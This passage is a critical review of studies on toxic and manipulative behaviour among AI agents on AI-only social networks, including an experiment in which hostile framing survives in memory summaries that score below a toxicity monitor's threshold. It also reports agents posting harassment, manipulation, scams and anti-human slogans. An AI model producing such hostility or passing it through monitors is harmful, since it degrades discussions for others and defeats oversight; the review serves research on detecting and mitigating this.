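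The paper's best evidence against the chance explanation is that the curve for toxic posts is significantly higher than the curve for non-toxic ones. The type of post clearly matters in some way. Mirroring would produce this difference, but a difference in activity might too. If about one post in ten is toxic, an agent that has commented on twenty toxic posts has typically also commented on some 180 harmless ones. Suppose every comment has a 2 percent chance of being toxic, whatever the post. An agent with twenty comments then has a 33 percent chance of having written a toxic one, and an agent with two hundred has a 98 percent chance. This affects the comparison if the curve for toxic posts includes all of an agent's toxic comments. If it includes only the comments on those toxic posts, the difference measures mirroring fairly directly, plus any effect of selection.

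They also compared posts they call highly toxic (the top 5 percent of toxicity scores) with posts they call medium (the next 5 percent). The curves for the two groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.117). They infer that beyond a certain level, more toxicity in a post makes little difference to the response.

That may be so, but a non-significant difference isn't evidence that the groups are equal, and the average probability was higher for the highly toxic posts. Both curves also approach 100 percent within fifty posts, which leaves little room for them to differ. The test also seems to treat the points along each curve as separate observations, although neighbouring points largely describe the same agents. This makes all the *p*-values for the curves hard to interpret, even the very small ones.

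### Two rates with the same numerator

To separate toxicity that posts provoke from toxicity that agents produce by themselves, Coppolillo and colleagues adapted two measures from research on people. Luceri, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility Paradox in Online Social Influence*, had studied how often Twitter users shared links that they had probably seen before, and how often they shared links without such exposure. The versions for toxic comments are the influence-driven toxic response rate (ITRR) and the spontaneous toxic response rate (STRR):

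ITRR = toxic comments on toxic posts / toxic posts commented on

STRR = toxic comments on non-toxic posts / all toxic comments

Suppose an agent has commented on 40 toxic posts, and 10 of those comments were toxic. It has also written 5 toxic comments on harmless posts. Its ITRR is 10 out of 40, or 25 percent, and its STRR is 5 out of its 15 toxic comments, or 33 percent.

The two rates were negatively correlated across agents (−0.814). Coppolillo and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between two kinds of agents, those that mostly react to toxic posts and those that become toxic without provocation. They suggest controlling what the reactive agents are exposed to and stricter safeguards on the output of the spontaneous ones.

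Much of this correlation comes from the formulas. Suppose two agents have the same model and description, and each has commented on four toxic posts and thirty-six harmless ones and written one toxic comment. If the first agent's toxic comment happened to be on a toxic post, its ITRR is 0.25 and its STRR is 0. If the second agent's was on a harmless post, its ITRR is 0 and its STRR is 1. A single comment from each is enough to make the first agent look purely reactive and the second purely spontaneous.

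More comments don't solve the problem. Let *n* be the number of toxic posts an agent has commented on, *k* its total number of toxic comments, and *a* the number of those that were on toxic posts. Then

ITRR = *a*/*n* and STRR = 1 − *a*/*k*

When an agent leaves a toxic comment on a toxic post instead of a harmless one, the first rate rises and the second falls. If *n* and *k* were the same for every agent, the correlation would be exactly −1, no matter what the agents were like.

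In reality *n* and *k* vary, which weakens the correlation, but not necessarily by much. Suppose every agent comments on two toxic posts and eighteen harmless ones, and each comment has a 30 percent chance of being toxic if the post is toxic and a 1 in 30 chance if it is harmless. Among the agents with at least one toxic comment, the correlation between ITRR and STRR is about −0.76. These agents differ only by chance, so the negative correlation arises without any reactive or spontaneous types.

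The original measures have the same feature. Luceri and colleagues found correlations of about −0.86 in both of their Twitter datasets and took them as support for the measures. But they restricted their study to users who had shared at least ten links, and they ignored the first two months of sharing to allow time to observe exposure. Coppolillo and colleagues report neither precaution, so agents with only one or two toxic comments may strongly influence the result.

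There may still be two kinds of agents on Chirper.ai. A better test would replace STRR with the share of harmless posts that an agent answers with abuse, since this rate shares no term with ITRR. If some agents are more abusive than others whatever post they are answering, the two rates would probably be positively correlated, and the trade-off would disappear.

The names of the two rates are also misleading for anyone looking for absorbed toxicity. An insult under a hostile post counts as influence-driven, although mirroring alone could explain it. A lasting effect of exposure would show up in the "spontaneous" toxicity, because an insult under the tomato post counts as spontaneous even if the agent has spent the whole week among hostile posts. Coppolillo and colleagues partly acknowledge this, saying that some spontaneous toxicity may come from earlier exposure they could not observe.

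### Would the number of comments predict toxicity as well?

Coppolillo and colleagues next tried to predict which agents would write at least *x* toxic comments, using only the number of toxic posts each agent had commented on. All four standard prediction methods they tried were right for about 87 percent of the agents. Predicting that every agent would write at least *x* toxic comments would have been right for about 61 percent, since that is the share that did.

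An improvement from 61 to 87 percent is large for such a simple predictor. But the number of toxic posts an agent has commented on also depends partly on how many comments it has made in total.

In a hypothetical network, half of the agents write three comments each and the other half write fifty. Every comment has a 10 percent chance of being toxic, whatever the agent has read. On average, 27 percent of the quiet agents and 99.5 percent of the busy ones write at least one toxic comment, which is 63 percent of all agents. A prediction that every busy agent will write a toxic comment and no quiet agent will is right for 86 percent of agents. These figures are very close to the audit's, although exposure has no effect in this network.

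The total number of comments might therefore predict toxicity about as well as the number of toxic posts does. The audit doesn't report this comparison, which would be easy to make with the same data. If the number of toxic posts still predicted toxicity among agents with equally many comments, chance alone would not explain the result. Mirroring and selection both could, because an agent that often answers hostile posts has more occasions to mirror them and may also have a quarrelsome description.

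The prediction also seems to use each agent's whole history. If an agent made its first toxic comment in March but met most of its toxic stimuli in April, the April stimuli would still count towards predicting that it turns toxic. A forecast should count only the stimuli an agent met before its first toxic comment.

### Instructions and models

Some agents wrote toxic comments without ever having commented on a toxic post. To find out whether their creators had asked for this, Coppolillo and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash check each agent's description for toxic instructions. It found none for about 68 percent of these agents. (The first version of the paper has 0.68 percent, but the paper's argument makes sense only with 68.) When it did find one, the subject was sex in 61 percent of cases and hate in 23 percent.

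Coppolillo and colleagues conclude from this result that instructions account for only a minority of these cases, and that earlier exposure, perhaps along with other unobserved influences, plays a substantive part. The first conclusion is reasonable for these agents, but the second doesn't follow, because they chose agents with no recorded exposure to toxic posts. The agents may have read such posts without commenting on them, but a default tendency to write toxic text explains their comments equally well, especially when the threshold labels a tenth of all texts toxic.

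The 68 percent of agents in the audit's test without toxic descriptions compares with about 85 percent of all agents in the data of Zhu and colleagues whose descriptions had no abusive content. If the two ways of checking descriptions are comparable, toxic descriptions were about twice as common among the agents in the audit's test (32 percent) as among agents in general (15 percent). Most agents that turn abusive may have had no instruction to do so, but Zhu and colleagues found that agents with harmless descriptions wrote less than half of the abusive text, even in harassment, the category where their share was most notable.

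An agent with a harmless description can still have an abusive character, because its model expands the description into a backstory. Zhu and colleagues found abusive backstories for 2.7 percent of the agents whose descriptions were not abusive. Such an agent would have hostile text in its context from the first day, but the audit would count it as having no toxic instruction.

The models behind the agents also changed over time. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) describes Chirper.ai as running on ChatGPT in the months after its launch, and Fadaei and colleagues say it moved from OpenAI's models to open ones around July 2023. If the open models wrote toxic text more often, an agent created that spring would have become more toxic in the summer regardless of what it had read. It would also have met more toxic posts, because the agents around it had changed models too. Exposure and toxicity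 would then have risen together without one causing the other. Coppolillo and colleagues report each model's share of the texts but don't separate their results by model.

### Whether agents recover

Coppolillo and colleagues say they don't know whether an agent's toxicity persists, grows or fades after a period of harmless posts. This limit matters more for absorbed toxicity than the hidden memories or the relative threshold. They propose following agents over time to find out whether early exposure has a lasting effect.

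The existing records might give a partial answer. A researcher could take only the comments on harmless posts and check whether an agent is more likely to be abusive when its previous ten stimuli were mostly toxic than when they were mostly harmless. Comparing each agent with itself would control for lasting differences in character between agents, and comparing comments from the same model and the same week would control for model changes. Fadaei and colleagues use a related design to study how masculine or feminine the agents' language is. They give each agent and each week a separate baseline, then test whether an agent's language moves towards that of the accounts it followed the week before.

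To test for recovery, one could follow agents that then commented on fifty harmless posts in a row and see whether their rate of abuse returned to its earlier level.

This would still be weaker than an experiment. The creator might have directed an agent into several quarrels on the same day, or the agent might have been answering hostile comments beneath a harmless post. But if the rate of abuse on harmless posts stayed flat, that would be fairly good evidence against a large absorbed effect.

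### Monitoring what agents read

Coppolillo and colleagues end their audit by suggesting that monitoring the toxic content an agent meets could give an early warning without access to its model, training data or instructions. They want platforms to track agents' reach and interactions on dashboards, to quarantine or sandbox agents with unusually high exposure, and to keep logs of what agents have encountered that protect privacy and that others can audit.

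A platform that can score the posts an agent reads for toxicity can also score the comments the agent writes, with the same classifier and usually with fewer texts to check. Scoring comments detects toxicity directly and lets the platform block a toxic comment before anyone sees it. Monitoring exposure as a warning system would be worth the extra effort if it predicted toxic comments before agents wrote them, and did so better than a simple count of comments, but the audit doesn't test either condition.

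The warnings would also be less accurate on a network with fewer toxic agents. The audit's figures imply that the simplest prediction method flagged about 87 percent of the toxic agents and 13 percent of the others. At those rates, if only 5 percent of agents were toxic, about three out of four warnings would be false. Many false warnings would probably concern agents that are merely busy. An agent that patiently answers hostile posts, as a moderator might, would also look dangerous, and quarantining it would remove civil replies from the threads that most need them.

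The proposal for logs is much stronger. If a platform recorded every post it placed in an agent's context, researchers would not have to infer exposure from comments, and they could count the hostile posts an agent read but did not comment on. If the platform also logged the memory text it loaded each time, researchers could check whether an old quarrel was in the context when the agent insulted a stranger.

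## What do other studies of AI-only social networks show?

Coppolillo and colleagues asked whether individual agents on Chirper.ai change. Other studies of that site, and of a newer network called Moltbook, mostly describe who writes toxic text and where it appears. These descriptions are still relevant to whether agents absorb toxicity, because toxicity that passes from agent to agent should appear in more and more agents that started out civil. If it comes from a few accounts instead, removing them should remove most of it. But a network can also have many slightly toxic agents that never affect each other, because every model has some default rate of toxicity.

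### A few toxic agents or many?

The earliest study, *Are you in a Masquerade?*, covers Chirper.ai's first three months, April to June 2023. More than 97 percent of the content scored below 0.5 for toxicity. The study concludes that a small proportion of accounts wrote a considerable amount of the toxic content. A few accounts wrote almost all of the trolling, and hatred of particular groups was even more concentrated. Some agents criticised others for toxic posts.

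Hashemi and Macy analysed 7 million English posts written by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024. They used Perspective with the same threshold and found that 31 percent of agents had written at least one toxic post. Most of the toxic posts came from moderately toxic agents rather than the worst few, which is also the usual pattern among people.

The earlier study says that over 99 percent of accounts had never published anything toxic, which seems to contradict Hashemi and Macy, but that figure is probably the share of accounts whose posts had an average toxicity score of 0.5 or less. An account has to be abusive most of the time to average above 0.5. Hashemi and Macy also followed agents for longer, so each agent had more chances to write something toxic.

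Their agents wrote about 219 posts each on average. If every agent had the 1.3 percent rate that Zhu and colleagues measured when they compared the site with the human network Mastodon, the chance that an agent with 219 posts had written a toxic one would be

1 − 0.987²¹⁹ ≈ 94 percent

The actual share is 31 percent. Part of the gap arises because many agents post much less than average, but agents probably also differ in how toxic they are. So the toxicity on Chirper.ai seems to come from a large minority of agents.

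If agents picked up toxicity from the accounts they follow, or preferred to follow accounts like themselves, toxic agents should tend to be linked to each other. Hashemi and Macy tested this with an assortativity coefficient, which is 0 if agents follow others regardless of toxicity and 1 if toxic and non-toxic agents follow only their own kind. The coefficient was 0.10 for agents with at least four toxic posts and agents with none, and 0.20 for Twitter users during the US midterm elections.

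Toxic agents therefore cluster less than toxic people do, which is some evidence against toxicity spreading along these links. But by another of their measures, links between the two groups were 1.66 times as common as expected by chance, which would mean that toxic agents don't cluster at all. Who an agent follows may also be a poor guide to what it reads, since Coppolillo and colleagues could not predict agents' comments from the accounts they followed.

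Hashemi and Macy also traced a hostile hashtag, #KillAllHumans. It started in May 2023 with an agent that had nine followers, and only 91 agents used it. #AIRights started with an agent that had 71 followers, and 1,833 agents used it. They think the first agent's position in the network explains the difference. That may be so, but models are probably also more willing to write about rights than about killing everyone.

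### Do agents on Chirper.ai influence each other?

To test for social influence, Hashemi and Macy converted each agent's posts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, averaged them, and compared agents with those they followed. They grouped the pairs by how long they had been connected, to separate later changes from the similarity that led one agent to follow the other. The similarity grew about sixfold over a year. It also grew among 4,805 agents without backstories, so backstories alone can't explain the increase.

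This is reasonable evidence that connected agents came to write more alike, but influence is only one possible cause. The site changed its models during that year, and its posts became easier for a detector to recognise as AI-written. Perhaps the whole network was converging on one style, in which case unconnected agents would have grown more alike too. The fairest test would compare connected and unconnected pairs over the same months. The measure also covers meaning in general, so two agents that both started posting about cats would count as influencing each other.

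Another of their experiments is more relevant to hostility. They trained a small model to predict whether an agent's posts were for or against humans, using equal numbers of each. It was right for 83 percent of agents when it had only their backstories, and for 85 percent when it also had their neighbours' posts and opinions. Most of the model's accuracy therefore came from the backstories. Even the small improvement could be due to selection, because agents tend to follow others that resemble them.

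Hashemi and Macy then tried to reduce toxic posting with a reminder they call Chain of Social Thought. They took 500 agents with a history of toxic posts and asked half of them whether they would share one of those posts again. They asked the other half the same question after telling them to consider how the post could affect other people's emotions. The second group was 43 percent less willing to share the post.

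The reminder is easy to add and may well be useful, but Hashemi and Macy measured only what agents said they would do, which they acknowledge is not the same as what agents post. Agents can also infer the desired answer from the reminder, and an agent that gives that answer in a survey might still write a new insult an hour later in a hostile thread.

### Harmful content on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in thousands of communities, and people are only supposed to watch. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that their owners install on their own computers. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent fetches a list of instructions from Moltbook's server and follows it. The agent checks the feed and may comment or write a post. Since February,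 agents have fetched the instructions every thirty minutes.

They labelled about 2.5 million posts and comments from the network's first forty days. Two experts had already labelled 44,376 posts, and software gave every other text the label of the group of posts it most resembled. By these labels, 27.6 percent of the texts were harmful, meaning toxic, manipulative or malicious. The toxic category, which covers insults, harassment and hate, made up only 3.1 percent. The rest of the harmful texts were mostly manipulation, such as flattery meant to win an agent over, along with scams and other malicious content.

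Ten authors out of 30,528 wrote 20.5 percent of the harmful texts, and Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that unsafe content is highly concentrated. But those ten authors simply wrote a lot. By the paper's own counts, they produced about 11 percent of *all* the labelled texts. Without them, the harmful share would fall only from 27.6 to about 25 percent. The average author had 28.7 percent of their texts flagged, so the labels give little support to the idea that a handful of accounts is the source. (Six of the ten also have nearly the same output and the same share of harmful texts, which suggests that they may be copies of one agent.)

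Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared each comment's label with that of the post above it. Only 29.8 percent of toxic comments were under toxic posts, while 61.0 percent of safe comments were under safe posts. They infer that toxic comments often come from the commenter's own behaviour and depend less on the post.

That comparison doesn't account for how rare toxic posts are. The table shows each figure next to the label's share of all texts, which is roughly what we'd expect the figure to be if commenters ignored the post.

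| Label | Share of all texts | Comments with this label that are under a post with the same label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39.2% | 61.0% | 1.6 |
| Edgy | 33.3% | 59.2% | 1.8 |
| Toxic | 3.1% | 29.8% | 9.6 |
| Manipulative | 17.3% | 38.9% | 2.2 |
| Malicious | 7.2% | 19.9% | 2.8 |

Toxic comments have the strongest link to the post above them. The true ratio is probably lower than 9.6, because hostile posts tend to attract more comments of every kind. If toxic posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as others, which is another study's figure for negative posts, the ratio would be about 3.

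The labelling method may also explain part of the link. Only 0.22 percent of the political texts counted as safe, so the software's labels seem to reflect the subject as well as the tone. A civil comment on a heated political post could have ended up in the toxic group because it resembled other political texts.

Still, about 70 percent of toxic comments were under posts that were not toxic. The agents can't have been mirroring the post in those cases, though some may have been replying to a hostile comment in the same thread. The rest could come from the model's default toxicity, a combative description of the agent, or something the agent had read earlier.

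### Why other studies found a friendlier network

Most other studies describe a calmer Moltbook. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) measured less toxicity there than in human discussions. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) found that anger was the main emotion in 63 of about 230,000 posts. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) used a keyword search and found about twenty times as many posts in favour of humans as against them. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a study of security risks, reports more harm than these studies but less than Zerhoudi and colleagues do.

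| Study | Period in 2026 | What it labelled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | January 28 to February 5 | Attitude to humans, by keyword | 9.9% of posts for, 0.5% against |
| Brach and colleagues | January 27 to February 7 | Sentiment of posts | 66.6% neutral, 19.5% positive, 13.9% negative |
| 10a Labs | January 28 to February 13 | Harm in posts, by language model | 18.3% harmful, of which 3.7 points toxic |
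| Zerhoudi and colleagues | January 27 to March 9 | Harm in posts and comments, by resemblance | 27.6% harmful, of which 3.1 points toxic |

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in labeling. For insults and hate alone, the last two studies found similar rates, 3.7 and 3.1 percent. Their results differ mainly on manipulation, a category that 10a Labs warns may be too broad. A warm message that flatters other agents into joining a scheme could count as positive in one study and manipulative in another.

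The sentiment figures may also be unreliable. Brach and colleagues appear to have used a classifier that another team later tested on 300 hand-labelled Moltbook texts. It classified only 39 percent of them correctly, not much better than chance. The anger figure came from a different classifier.

The results also depend on when the data were collected. Zhang and colleagues report that average sentiment fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours as many new agents joined at the end of January. This could have happened without negativity spreading between agents, if the newcomers were less cheerful than the first arrivals. Then, on February 9, 96 percent of posts did nothing but mint a digital token. That many token posts lower the measured toxicity rate even if the remaining agents are as rude as before.

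Sampling has a similar effect. Posts on Moltbook are calmer than comments, so studies that label only posts miss much of the friction. A single person can also distort the totals. 10a Labs found 7,179 spam posts from two accounts on January 31, most of them containing the slogan "No more humans", with almost 5,000 arriving in one minute. If the classifier flagged them all, they made up 17 percent of the harmful posts in the study. 10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts, which could have posted this spam without learning hostility from other agents.

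### Hostility within a thread

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that hostility spreads within a discussion. They used a language model to label as hostile any post or comment that openly attacked another agent. Under hostile posts, 13.7 percent of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6 percent under other posts. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9 percent of the comments after it were too, compared with 11.1 percent when it was not.

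Feng and colleagues call this contagion, but they also found that most hostile comments got no reply and that the replies were mostly neutral. Threads may instead be hostile because their subject is divisive or because they attract combative agents. A hostile post could also explain the result for first comments, since it can provoke both the first comment and the later ones even if no commenter reads the others. Comparing threads under the same kind of post would help. A better test would be whether the agents in a hostile thread were ruder in their next one.

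Feng and colleagues followed individual agents on Moltbook over time, but they measured how closely the agents' writing matched their profiles, not how toxic it was. The average similarity fell from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Agents can evidently drift from their profiles, but joining the token craze would count as drift just as much as becoming toxic would.

*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) used a longer record, from January 27 to May 6, and classified replies as negative, neutral or positive. After a negative post or comment, 29.7 percent of replies were negative. Shuffling the replies at random lowered this to 19.6 percent, so tone carries over to some extent, but 53.4 percent of the replies to negative texts were neutral. Removing the most active tenth of agents lowered the share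 of negative replies to 23.5 percent, which suggests that a busy minority accounts for much of the effect.

They also tested whether negativity carries over from one day to the next. The average sentiment of a day's posts had a correlation of 0.55 with that of the same day's comments and 0.54 with that of the next day's comments. Since the next-day correlation was no higher, they conclude there is little evidence of delayed spread.

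That test is too strict. A lasting effect doesn't have to be stronger the next day than it was at first, and a correlation of 0.54 hardly suggests that the effect had vanished. But a correlation like this would also arise if the whole network spent a week on a gloomy topic. We can't tell from daily averages whether the agents that read negative posts on Monday wrote the negative comments on Tuesday. Negative sentiment also isn't the same as toxicity, since an agent can complain about losing its memory without insulting anyone.

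### Who is behind the accounts

These results are harder to interpret when people can steer the agents. Owners on Moltbook write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. 10a Labs reports that people could also post directly through agent accounts, and cites an analysis estimating that human influence may affect most active accounts. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaks during business hours in North America and Europe, and that 13.7 percent of agents showed signs of coordination. In the largest case, 136 agent names posted the same text 2,411 times.

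If an owner sees their agent insulted and tells it to retaliate, its posts can look the same as if it had absorbed toxicity from what it read. In both cases, the agent reads hostile posts, becomes hostile, and stays hostile in other threads. Only the owner's files would show that a person had intervened.

Another gap is which models the agents use. Agents run on their owners' computers, so an owner can switch models without telling anyone. The main fields in the dataset by Brach and colleagues include each post's author, time, community and votes, but not the model.

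It is unclear whether Moltbook agents remember anything between sessions. Zerhoudi and colleagues say they have no lasting memory, whereas 10a Labs describes a file called MEMORY.md that provides continuity. Both may be right about different agents. This uncertainty is a serious gap for research on absorbed toxicity, because an agent without lasting memory could absorb toxicity only through retraining.

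None of these studies randomly assigned agents to read hostile posts. The closest evidence comes from Zerhoudi and colleagues, who used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to make before-and-after comparisons. New agents' activity fell by 88 percent when the site limited what they could do on their first day. Posts per day fell by 48 percent after the instructions were redesigned around March 1. These comparisons show that a shared file can strongly affect thousands of agents at once, but the changes concerned how much agents post, not how much hostility they read.

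Moltbook supplies both the instructions and the feed, so it could run a random-exposure experiment fairly easily by hiding hostile posts from a random half of agents.

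## Can toxicity persist in an agent's memory?

Researchers couldn't establish whether agents on Moltbook remember anything between sessions. In a laboratory, they can decide what each agent remembers and read everything it stores, as Wang and colleagues did in May 2026. Wang and colleagues report that a summary of a hostile discussion can make later agents more hostile even when a toxicity classifier rates the summary as harmless. Their experiment establishes that one hostile agent causes others to write toxic text, but it is much less clear how much of that effect passes through memory.

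### What agents store

The simplest memory is a transcript. If the scaffolding reloads it, every insult comes back word for word, and a classifier can find it. A running summary takes less room. After each message, a model receives the old summary and the new message and writes a new summary:

new summary = Summarise(old summary, new message)

The system then works from the summary instead of the full text. If the first summary describes a thread as a bitter fight, later summaries may keep that description long after the insults are gone.

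Chat assistants often store a list of statements about the user instead. According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT may add to this list at every turn and Claude at the end of a session. In the simplest design, the software puts the whole list in front of every new question, whatever the question is about.

Harmless memories can also change an agent's behaviour. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes how agents become less safe as they accumulate ordinary memories from many separate tasks. For example, routine work near passwords can make an agent less careful with them. An experiment on hostile memories therefore needs a control group with the same number of harmless ones.

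### Two threads that differ in one instruction

Wang and colleagues took 200 posts from the Reddit community r/politics, leaving out any that Detoxify scored as toxic, and generated two discussions of each. The first agent's system prompt told it to respond with hostility in one discussion and constructively in the other. The later agents had a neutral prompt that described an engaged user. The post, the order of the agents and the random seed were the same in both discussions, so any systematic difference in what the later agents wrote must come from the first agent's instruction.

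In the main version, a thread has four messages, each replying to the one before. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote both the messages and the summaries, which had to stay under 80 words.

Let μ be the average toxicity score of all messages in a thread except the first agent's. The average downstream shift for a post is

Δμ = μ(hostile thread) − μ(neutral thread)

Leaving out the first agent matters, because its own insults would otherwise produce a large shift even if nobody else reacted to them.

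The second measure concerns summaries that a safety monitor would let through. For a threshold τ, the sub-threshold propagation gap (SPG) is

SPG(τ) = E[score of next message | summary scores below τ, hostile thread] − E[score of next message | summary scores below τ, neutral thread]

where E stands for the average. If the gap is above zero, the monitor is passing summaries from threads in which hostility is still spreading.

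Every summary passed at a threshold of 0.5. The messages that followed them scored 0.141 on average in the hostile threads and 0.001 in the neutral ones. A difference this consistent would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million experiments. Scores in the hostile threads varied widely, and at least one in twenty later messages scored 0.93 or more, so some agents with neutral instructions became openly abusive.

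Wang and colleagues call this "memory laundering", because the summary drops the insults but keeps the hostile framing. The framing probably survived partly because the summariser was told to capture the "key points and tone" of the discussion. A summariser told to record only the arguments might pass on less of that framing.

Summaries of the hostile threads also scored higher than summaries of the neutral ones, averaging 0.085 compared with 0.0007, so a monitor that looked for unusually high scores might have caught many of them. Wang and colleagues report that lower thresholds wouldn't help, because at least 99 percent of summaries passed even at 0.03. That contradicts their own average, because if 99 percent of the summaries score below 0.03 and none reaches 0.5, the average for the hostile threads can't be much above 0.04.

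### The summary or the message above it?

The agents behind the headline result saw both a summary and the message they were answering, which for the second agent in the chain was the original insult. The difference between 0.141 and 0.001 therefore includes simple mirroring. To separate the summary's influence from the message's, Wang and colleagues varied what the later agents could see.

| What later agents saw | Average shift | Gap (SPG) | Final message, hostile thread | 95th percentile, hostile thread |
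|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole thread, no summary | 0.268 | – | 0.143 | 0.93 |
| Only the message being answered | 0.166 | – | 0.017 | 0.90 |
| Only the summary | 0.012 | 0.097 | 0.033 | 0.68 |
| The summary and the message being answered | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.147 | 0.93 |

Seeing the whole thread had the largest effect. Adding a summary to the message an agent was answering raised the average shift only from 0.166 to 0.168. On this measure, the message directly above an agent's own can explain nearly all the toxicity in the main experiment.

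When agents saw only the message they were answering, the hostility had almost disappeared by the final message, which had an average score of 0.017. When they also saw a summary, the final message averaged 0.147, about the same as when they could read the whole thread. The summary seems to have kept the quarrel going. Wang and colleagues don't emphasize this comparison, but it may be their best evidence that memory makes hostility last.

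### Two numbers that don't fit together

When later agents saw only the summary, they showed an average shift of 0.012 but a gap of 0.097, eight times as large. The two figures should be close, because both average the same toxicity scores for later messages. The gap only leaves out messages that follow a summary above the threshold, and here there were no such summaries. The figures are close when agents also see the message being answered (0.168 and 0.140). Wang and colleagues nevertheless interpret the difference as two kinds of influence, with the shift measuring overt toxicity and the gap measuring a hidden effect of memory.

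The paper's appendices describe the set-up in detail but don't explain the difference. Averaging over different messages can't explain it either. A chain has three messages after the first agent's. Even if the whole effect fell on one of them, the shift for that message would be about

3 × 0.0115 ≈ 0.035

which is far below 0.097. The 95th percentile raises the same problem. If one message in twenty scored at least 0.68, the average score must be at least 0.05 × 0.68 = 0.034, nearly three times the reported shift. (This assumes that the neutral threads scored about 0.001, as they did in the other conditions.)

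So the figures in that row can't all describe the same set of messages. The final messages' figure of 0.033 fits the small shift well, because 0.033 spread over three messages is 0.011. That makes 0.012 somewhat more believable than 0.097, but only the original data could show which is right. Wang and colleagues have released their code, and a run takes four to eight hours, so somebody could check this fairly quickly.

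If 0.012 is right, a summary alone has a real but small effect and matters mainly when there is also a hostile message to answer, whereas if 0.097 is right, the summary alone accounts for more than half of the effect.

The effect also depends on the shape of the discussion. With the whole thread visible, the average shift fell from 0.268 in a chain to 0.107 in a branching thread and 0.025 in one where each message drew five replies. A single hostile agent apparently has less influence when many others are posting. When the hostile agent posted repeatedly, the shift in the two branching layouts rose to 0.225 and 0.060, respectively. Summaries also had a smaller effect in branching threads, with a gap of 0.049.

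### Cleaning before and after the summary

Wang and colleagues tested several remedies. For the remedies that clean or filter text, toxic text is any text with a Detoxify score above 0.5. The table shows the average shift and the gap for GPT-4o mini and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. A dash means they reported no result.

| Remedy | GPT-4o mini: shift | GPT-4o mini: gap | Llama: shift | Llama: gap |
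|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.015 |
| Rewrite toxic summaries | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.081 | 0.003 |
| Leave toxic messages out of the summary | 0.041 | 0.103 | – | – |
| Replace toxic messages with a placeholder before storing them | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Rewrite toxic messages before storing them | 0.007 | 0.0006 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Preference training | – | – | 0.061 | 0.009 |
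| Rewrite both messages and summaries | – | – | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Rewrite both, plus preference training | – | – | 0.006 | 0.001 |

Their main advice is to clean text before summarising it. For GPT-4o mini, cleaning the messages first almost eliminated the gap, while rewriting the finished summaries left more than half of it. An open insult can score above 0.9 for toxicity, so the filter catches it. Once the summariser has turned the insult into a remark about a heated exchange, the score is below 0.5 and the filter misses it.

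Cleaning a message before any agent stores it also removes the insult from the thread, not just from memory. Later agents never read it, so the hostile thread becomes nearly the same as the neutral one. This is a good way to protect agents, but because it prevents exposure, we can learn little from its success about whether the insult would have affected them through the summary or through the thread.

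The late-cleaning results are harder to accept. No summary reached 0.5 before the remedies, so a rule that rewrites only summaries above 0.5 should have changed nothing. Yet the average shift fell from 0.168 to 0.024. Perhaps these runs also hid the message being answered, since their summaries averaged 0.012, close to the 0.014 in the summary-only runs and well below the 0.085 in the headline runs. If so, the fair comparison is with the summary-only gap of 0.097, and the rewriting would have done almost nothing.

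That guess doesn't explain the third row of the table. Wang and colleagues count leaving toxic messages out of the summary as cleaning after the fact, but the formula in their appendix checks each message *before* the summariser sees it. If the insult never entered a summary and the agents saw only summaries, they had nothing hostile to react to, yet the gap was 0.103. If they could also see the insult itself, a gap is unsurprising and isn't evidence of laundering. The advice to clean early is sensible because open insults are easier to detect than hostile framing, but these measurements support it less than they seem to.

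### A much smaller gap on Llama

Without any remedy, Llama's gap was 0.015 (standard error 0.008), about a tenth of GPT-4o mini's and not clearly different from zero. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gap to stronger safety training. But Llama doesn't seem to resist hostile threads, since its average shift was 0.130, not much below GPT-4o mini's 0.168, and one in twenty of its later messages scored 0.90 or more.

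A likelier reason is that many of Llama's summaries scored above 0.5, which excludes the messages after them from the gap. If nearly all of the summaries had passed, the gap should have been close to the shift. Rewriting toxic summaries also reduced the shift to 0.081, which is only possible if there were toxic summaries to rewrite. Llama may have carried the hostility forward more openly, in summaries that a monitor would catch. (An early version of its summariser repeated its whole prompt instead of summarising, which would have copied the insults directly, but Wang and colleagues say they fixed this.)

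The Llama results also give less support to the advice about order. Replacing toxic messages before storing them left the gap at 0.014, and rewriting the finished summaries gave a smaller gap than rewriting the messages. The errors are large relative to the gaps, so neither result is strong evidence.

Preference training, which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, roughly halved Llama's shift. Wang and colleagues trained the model to answer hostile threads as it would neutral ones. They gave it the hostile context, with the replies from the neutral threads as the preferred answers and the more toxic replies from the hostile threads as the rejected ones. The worst messages were still very toxic, with a 95th percentile of 0.78. Combining all the remedies reduced the shift to 0.006. Wang and colleagues report only toxicity for these remedies, so it's unclear whether the cleaned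 discussions were still worth reading.

### Is this absorbed toxicity?

The experiment shows that reading toxic text makes agents write it, and does so more convincingly than any study of Chirper.ai or Moltbook. No agent chose its thread, so selection can't explain the result, and chance is a very poor explanation with 200 pairs.

But it doesn't show that the effect lasts once an agent turns to something else, because every later message belonged to the same four-message thread as the insult. An agent that reads that a discussion has become heated and then joins it is responding to its current situation. The summary-only runs come closest to showing this, because the agent couldn't see the insult, but it was still taking part in the quarrel. Nobody loaded the summary into the memory of an agent that was about to answer an unrelated question.

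The study also has no recovery period, so it doesn't measure how many friendly messages it would take for the hostile framing to drop out of the summary. An 80-word limit might remove it quickly, since new material has to replace something. Or the summariser might keep the word "heated" for weeks because each version copies the last.

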